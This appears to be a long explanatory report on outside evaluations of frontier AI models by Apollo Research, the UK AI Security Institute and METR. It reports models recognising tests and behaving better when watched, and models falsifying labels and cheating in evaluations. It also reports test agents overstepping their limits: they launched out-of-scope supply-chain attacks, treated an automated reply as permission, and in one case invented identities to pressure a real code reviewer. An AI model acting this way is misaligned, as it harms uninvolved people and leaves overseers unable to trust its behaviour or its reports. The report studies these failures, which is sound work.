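At one high reasoning setting, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of runs, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of runs. Apollo couldn't compare Astra with Sol because it had no access to Sol's chain of thought. Given Astra's awareness and the short testing period, Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour provided little evidence about whether the model was aligned.

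People have drawn very different conclusions from these results. OpenAI presents Astra as better aligned than Sol, but *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong post, cites the same 0.17% as part of "strong evidence of misalignment".

Voiced awareness alone can't easily explain the drop from 36%. If Astra never lied when it voiced suspicion, and lied as often as Sol otherwise, it would still have falsified labels in about a fifth of runs. This estimate is rough because the awareness rates cover all of Apollo's environments, not just this task. Astra could also have recognised many tests without writing it down. The improvement in this scenario is real, but it doesn't show how Astra behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

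In a test closer to ordinary use, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks with both models, using simulated tool responses. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra voiced awareness of being tested more often (9.6% of tasks against 2.8%), but it still had about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model voiced awareness. This supports OpenAI's claim for that kind of work, although OpenAI ran the whole exercise itself, and its monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

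Other evaluators have the same difficulty. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview carried on with sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while the later Opus 4.7 did not seem to share the problem. It warned about evaluation awareness and the limited number of scenarios it had tested.

### The case for white-box access

In May 2026 Apollo Research and the AI auditing institute AVERI argued that outside evaluators need to see and alter what happens inside a model. Apollo starts from the claim that models can recognise tests and change their behaviour as a result, which the o3 experiment supports. Apollo also says evaluators must assume that this awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That is a sensible precaution, but Apollo's own analysis of GPT-5 found no consistent effect.

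Apollo then argues that a deceptive model which recognises tests could behave well in all of them and badly after release. If so, a clean result is much weaker evidence. This matters outside research because, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out, many safety policies tighten precautions only when a model shows a dangerous ability in testing. Apollo argues that black-box tests might fail to reveal a deceptive model of this kind, but does not claim to have found one that has been released.

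Reading a model's chain of thought is not enough to tell whether it suspects a test. Anthropic looked for signs of awareness in the internal activity of Mythos Preview, partly with detectors trained on contrasting pairs of prompts. It found them in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned its suspicions in only 0.8%. Using another method, which translates internal activity into ordinary language, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

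These figures are less certain than they look, because nobody can check the detectors against an independent record of what a model suspected. There is also reason to doubt the chain of thought, since OpenAI found that Astra's contained less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' did and that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI concluded that the field needs auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post by one Apollo and one OpenAI researcher, stresses that current models still offer a chance to study such reasoning directly.

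Apollo's next premise is that access to a model's internals can reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. An evaluator could look for internal signs of deception or awareness of being tested, and could also suppress that awareness to see whether behaviour changes. Anthropic tried suppression with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Such a test is more convincing than detection alone, for the same reason that the o3 experiment was. But suppressing one internal signal might disturb others, so an evaluator would need to check that the altered model still worked normally. Apollo also says that training is less likely to hide internal signals than outward ones, but its post offers little evidence for this.

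Apollo points out that some developers already use these methods. If outside evaluators can't use them too, they have to take the developer's most important evidence on trust. Apollo therefore asks that outside evaluators get whatever access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that something else would work as well. At a minimum, Apollo wants them to have the raw chain of thought, the ability to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to the model's internal activity.

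Developers' main objections concern security and trade secrets. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examined these for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They list seven risks of giving outsiders access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
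- ways around its safeguards
- accidental leaks
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the evaluation has ended

Apollo replies briefly that deeper access is compatible with security and could take place in isolated environments, but it leaves the details to future research. Hurel and colleagues answer the objection more fully. They rate each risk separately for six kinds of access and match the risks to precautions, such as giving evaluators only what they need and for a limited time. They also specify whether the developer, the evaluator or both are responsible for each precaution. On this approach, a security risk is a reason to control a particular kind of access rather than to refuse everything beyond black-box testing.

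Where a developer has built a way to suppress a model's awareness of being tested for use in its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to use it through an interface. This would probably expose fewer secrets than Apollo's other requests. The evaluator could compare the model's behaviour with and without the suppression, and would not need a copy of the model. But the result would depend on the developer's tool, so the evaluator would still need some access to the model's internal activity to check that the tool worked. Apollo has since sought broader access, and in November 2026 it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months.

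## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Apollo can ask developers for deeper access to their models but can't compel them to give it. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and has money and expertise that private evaluators lack, but it too can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

### What a government evaluator has and what it lacks

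The British government created the institute in November 2023 and has backed it with £360 million, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By May 2026 it had about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was due to receive about $10 million that year. Because the institute is publicly funded, it does not need developers' fees. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his shares in Anthropic after he joined.

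A state body can also draw on secret information. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains that working out how a model could contribute to an attack often requires highly sensitive knowledge of methods and of the people who might use them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps the institute design its hacking tests. But the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't check it.

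The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train their models. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed the lack of a legal right of access among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wanted a separate regulator to have enforcement powers and the institute to supply technical evidence.

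CAISI's work with OpenAI is voluntary as well. Such agreements can benefit the developer. In July 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

The institute's voluntary access to models soon proved fragile. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every leading Western model, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg,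 according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that on 12 October Narayan announced the institute was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The law had not changed, and ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained that the security plans Narayan announced the same day put no obligation on AI developers. The institute's access therefore depends on another government as well as on the companies.

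### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The institute measures hacking ability partly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find data hidden in a computer system. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

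These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack can require dozens of connected steps. The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for an attacker to find. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

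The model works alone, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The institute averages the number of steps the model completes over several attempts, which shows progress that a pass-or-fail score would not show. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, although it never finished.

The institute published its first results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. It tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in May. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

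| Model | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 in the first report, 3 of 10 in a later one | Never in the first report |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the first GPT-5.5 results, and Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports those for the newer checkpoint.

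Ten attempts are too few to reliably detect small differences in ability. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, their completion counts would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time by chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, because no model had finished that range before.

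The first version failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the network's office IT systems, so the result is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

These tests let outsiders check Anthropic's claims. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities, and Epoch AI reports that sceptics suspected the company of exaggerating them. The institute confirmed that the model was a clear advance on earlier ones. But GPT-5.5 then did about as well on The Last Ones as the first version of Mythos Preview had, so Anthropic's model was less exceptional than its restricted release might suggest.

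### What an undefended network leaves out

The Last Ones has no security staff and little of the defensive software that companies use. A model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, which might get a real intruder shut out within minutes. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

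The test's token limit could make a model look weaker than it is. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute did not expect any model released in 2026 to solve it. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and this time the designers did not plant a route of weaknesses for the attacker to find.

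On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved the simulation. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

An error in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so the results are poor evidence that the models could break in from outside. But if Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why both Astra models succeeded and Sol didn't.

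Zero Energy was also not a fully defended network. It had automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack, and the institute had switched off one standard Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no real users or cloud services.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Because the test had no defenders, its results may apply more directly to a company that leaves alerts unanswered overnight.

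### When test agents reached real people

In July 2026 one of the institute's evaluations affected people who were not involved in it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models on two cyber ranges in a total of 122 runs. It let the agents use the live internet, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some directed at real people and organisations.

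Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the project's code reviewer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The institute had given these agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them what else they could or could not do online. They had therefore not escaped from a closed environment, unlike the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face earlier that month. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. The faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went outside the test even when they had what they needed to solve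 it properly.

The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute had no system designed to monitor the evaluation in real time. According to its own list of work, it had published a finding a week earlier that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It admitted that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved.

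The incident also provided some evidence about the models' propensities. GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from one of its 35 runs, so Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs. These figures are hard to interpret as rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. According to the institute's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is also uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised that it was acting against real people.

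A mistake in a test of AI agents can produce a wrong result, as one in the muon experiment could, but it can also harm people who never agreed to take part, so the evaluator needs its own safeguards. The institute promised live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access, and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. It also planned to have METR review the incident.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar accident at Irregular, the security company. A setup error had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and a model attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI said it would review how it handles evaluators' requests for internet access and reduced safeguards. The review is a reasonable precaution, but it could give developers more control over outside tests.

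Stricter isolation also makes a test less realistic. The institute ran Zero Energy without internet access, which protected outsiders but denied the models resources that a real attacker would have.

### Comparing the results with OpenAI's account of Astra

OpenAI had classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws on its own. Zero Energy later gave this claim some independent support, though results from one small simulated network can't show what Astra could do to many real ones.

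The institute's results gave less support to OpenAI's claim about Astra's disposition, made in its system card, that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The institute had tested Astra before its release, again with the cyber classifiers off, and published the results on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

The institute tested whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) that was outside the scope of its task. This time the whole internet was simulated. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

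Both accounts could be accurate, because a model's average behaviour on ordinary work can improve while its behaviour in a rare and dangerous situation gets worse. Much of OpenAI's evidence came from replaying its employees' programming tasks, where a model seldom has reason to attack anyone. The institute chose a situation in which breaking the rules might help the model succeed.

The share of completed attacks also depends on both a model's ability and its inclination to attack. Suppose Astra and Sol each attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra nearly always succeeded while Sol succeeded in one of every five attempts. Astra would complete attacks in almost 30% of runs and Sol in 6%, although they were equally willing to try. But the institute found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than the earlier models, so greater skill is probably not the whole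 explanation.

Unclear instructions can't fully explain the result either. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking first is better than not asking, but it offers little protection if the model accepts an automated reply as approval.

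The institute's main doubt about its results was whether Astra realised it was in a simulation. In April 2026 the institute had found that an agent in one of its closed test environments could identify the institute by name. If Astra thought no real person would be affected, it may have been less careful than it would be outside a test. The July incident makes that explanation less reassuring, because Mythos 5 had taken similar actions when real people were involved.

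OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the 29.2% figure is not an estimate of what happens when customers use Astra. OpenAI had already recognised that Astra might cause harm by acting without authorisation as well as by helping malicious people. The institute's test identified a specific situation in which Astra acted without authorisation more often than its predecessor, which is a reason to rely less on the model's own restraint and more on the safeguards around it.

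The institute based its approach partly on earlier incidents and warned that such tests can't cover kinds of failure that no model has yet shown. It described finding those kinds of failure as an urgent, unsolved technical problem.

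## METR's checks on Anthropic's account of its models and research speed

The UK AI Security Institute could compare OpenAI's claims about GPT-6 Astra with results from its own tests. METR has also checked Anthropic's claims by reading the company's written arguments about risk and judging whether the evidence supports them.

METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 when it estimated the model's time horizon. Reviewing a risk report on the same model is a different task. METR looks at what Anthropic claims, whether the evidence is good enough and whether the argument leaves out a danger, and it may not need to run the model.

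A review can cover matters that outsiders can't test, such as how much a company's staff rely on a model. But the reviewer starts from evidence that the developer chose and mostly collected. A careful reviewer can find a gap in an argument much more easily than a wrong number in a table.

### Two reviews of reports on sabotage

In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that a model might deliberately sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted text and agreed with Anthropic's assessment. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists this review under a new programme. Under that programme, METR planned to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public reports on the industry.

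In March 2026 METR separately reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, the first dated 11 February. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator with AI-written summaries, METR found the risk low but worried that the model's awareness of being tested weakened the evidence about its alignment.

Apollo Research had declined to give a verdict on the same model for much the same reason. METR could still reach a conclusion because the risk of sabotage also depends on what a model can do and how likely the company is to notice it.

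### A conclusion METR accepted and an argument it did not

METR's third review, in May 2026, covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged that the evidence was not enough to establish it.

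Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. It also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". This kind of mistake matters more in a small survey. If nine of ten people answer no and the tenth leaves the question blank, counting the blank as a no makes the result look unanimous.

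METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which focused on full automation. AI could speed up AI research a great deal while people still do part of the work, so showing that a model can't replace researchers does not show that it is safe.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the only evidence had been what was in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not carry out R&D by itself in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

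The second point is reasonable for a model that had been on sale for three months, since many customers would have had a reason to announce such a success. It would be very weak evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use. This evidence also came after the release, so the argument Anthropic published in February did not adequately support its claim at the time.

Anthropic planned to revise its report in response, so METR wrote a second review that anticipated the changes. METR recommended that readers use the original review, which describes the report as METR first received it. Otherwise, the corrections might have hidden that an outsider had found faults.

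Outsiders could not have fully done this review themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it unpublished.

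METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, reframe the questions and offer finer-grained answer choices. It also asked for other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, did discuss acceleration short of full automation. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. It was less confident of this than before, because its models scored so high on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer registered improvements.

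The factor of two matters because Anthropic has set a safety threshold there. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have taken steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor AI development inside the company.

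METR received a private version of the August report as well as the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two:

| | Anthropic's statement about the speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| Public version | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

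METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR was right about this. The public sentence was not false, because it matched Anthropic's central estimate. But nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and readers could not have known that Anthropic was so close to its threshold or thought it might already have passed it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's overall conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

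In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, about twelve weeks after the public report, and until then outsiders had only the report's more reassuring wording.

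### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger project that ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR wanted to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. It was concerned that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly accelerated AI research.

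The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see. Among other things, this included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- past data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models
- figures for training compute (the computing power used to train models) and for staff numbers
- counts of code written and spending on AI agents
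- internal surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them
- about 15 interviews with important staff

METR and Anthropic agreed in advance on the scope of the interviews, which excluded some especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic also refused to provide relevant information.

Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team often, collected data, ran analyses and gave feedback. METR believed that nobody else at the company knew more about measuring the acceleration of its research. The researchers' help probably prevented misunderstandings, but it also meant that the people explaining the data worked for the company under review.

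Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Its assessment therefore falls between a review and a measurement. METR chose its own methods and did its own calculations but worked mostly from numbers Anthropic had produced.

### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's main published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, so analysts can compare models tested on different benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

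The figure is a ratio of two slopes. In the simplest version of the calculation, the analyst divides the models into those before and after a chosen date and fits a straight line to the scores in each group. The slope of each line is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(s − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is a model's date in years, s is its score, and t̄ and s̄ are the averages for the group. The slope b is the number of points gained per year. The speed-up is the later slope divided by the earlier one.

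Suppose that four early models came out half a year apart and scored 100, 108, 113 and 121. The formula gives a slope of 13.6 points a year. If three later models, also half a year apart, scored 134, 147 and 160, their slope is 26 points a year. The speed-up is 26 / 13.6, or about 1.9. (These scores are invented.)

With so few models, one score can change the speed-up a lot. If the last model in the example had scored 163 instead of 160, the speed-up would have been 2.1. The earlier slope matters just as much. If early progress had been 11 points a year instead of 13.6, the same later scores would have given a speed-up of 2.4.

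A ratio can also make a single jump look like a lasting change of pace. Suppose the three later models had scored 128, 148 and 155. The fitted line would rise 27 points a year, and the speed-up would be about 2. But the whole difference would come from one 20-point jump, after which progress returned to roughly its old pace.

As thezvi explains, someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. METR also had scores for three newer, unreleased Anthropic models, which it called Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Their scores made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

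Including these newer models also raised METR's estimate above the speed-up of 1.7 that Anthropic had published in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Models at the end of a trend line have the most influence on its slope, so METR's most important data points were also the ones that no outsider could check by running the model.

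### How firm the estimate is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not cover the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, and these make a large difference:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same question, with other assumptions about the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 |
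| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The second row reflects a basic problem with the index, which is that a point on it has no natural size, unlike a minute or a metre. The analyst has to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and that assumption determines whether a rise from 147 to 160 is as much progress as a rise from 100 to 113. An assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster. METR tried several assumptions and said most fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa.

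A speed-up of 1.1 would be almost no speed-up, so the index can't establish by itself that the speed of Anthropic's progress has doubled. METR's confidence in a figure near two has to come partly from its other evidence, much of which the public can't see.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the 1.4 figure for a comparison that includes other companies' models. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025. If the company was then partly catching up with competitors, its own record would exaggerate the change in the pace of AI research. But Anthropic may also have gained more from AI than other companies, in which case 1.4 would understate its speed-up.

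*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's report, lists METR's reasons why it might be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on less well-defined work. But growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and some growth rates had recently risen further.

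METR had read Anthropic's private estimate of just under two before it finished its own analysis, which produced a figure of about two. Its team started out sceptical. METR wrote that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing compute. This scepticism makes it less likely that the team simply found what it expected, but Anthropic's estimate could still have influenced its choice among analyses that fitted about equally well.

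### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was most confident in its finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute use grew both before and after October 2025, so compute could explain why scores began to rise faster only if its growth had also sped up.

METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Part of its reasoning, as Rodriguez summarises it, was that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

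The 80% is a subjective estimate, and METR stressed how uncertain it was. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one of them told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the estimate, so readers can't judge whether 80% is better supported than, say, 50%.

Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed-up due to AI, so a doubling of the overall pace of progress doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without that contribution would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below two. This rough calculation leaves out the help researchers already got from AI before October 2025, so the full effect of AI could be larger.

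Staff accounts suggest much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual productivity differs from the speed of a whole company.

AI can speed up staff's own work much more than it speeds up research overall. Suppose half of a research project's time goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on waiting for training runs that AI does not shorten. The project then takes about 54% as long as before, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Staff could therefore be right about their own work even if the company's models were improving at only twice the old rate.

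One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that with AI's help they now try many more. Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

Counts of code are also hard to interpret. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used economic models to interpret the figure, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. He noted that others at METR disagreed.

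*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, shows how much such claims imply when taken literally. If AI made staff four times as productive, Anthropic should be equally happy with no AI and staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings, writing and thinking. The post's writer thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

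### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic used this right to remove "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely. It could also tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had more freedom here than in its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where OpenAI could block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

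Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

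His safety argument is plausible, since publishing a research method that had doubled a company's pace could help others do the same. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Without seeing the evidence, readers can't tell which redactions were necessary for safety and which only protected a commercial advantage.

The redactions affect some findings more than others. Readers can see the main AECI estimate, its interval and how much the estimate changes under other assumptions. They can check part of the estimate against public results for released models. For unreleased models, they have to trust that Anthropic's scores are accurate and that the company gave METR a fair selection of data.

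Outsiders also have to trust METR on the share due to AI and on possible bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see what changed METR's mind or judge whether it should have changed again.

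METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Another team of experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same material, so the redactions are more harmful than they would be if the evidence clearly pointed one way.

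A possible remedy is to let other trusted people see the full version. The blogger thezvi supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators or officials could then test METR's reasoning without giving the details to competitors, although they would need technical help to do it well.

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its research speed "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its safety policy. That analysis could show how Anthropic interprets the evidence, but it would not replace an outside check unless Anthropic also released enough data for others to repeat the calculations.

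### Disagreements about the result

Most of the METR team on the project concluded that progress had roughly doubled, but METR reported disagreement and considerable uncertainty within the team. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports that the redactions limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and described the project as her colleagues' work, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and said it looked as if the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its published review, METR had called this only plausible, but it was judging the models Anthropic had in July, which predated the newest ones in the assessment.

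McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it hard to say exactly how much. Since the August report, then, Anthropic and METR have disagreed more about how plainly to describe the speed-up to the public than about its size.

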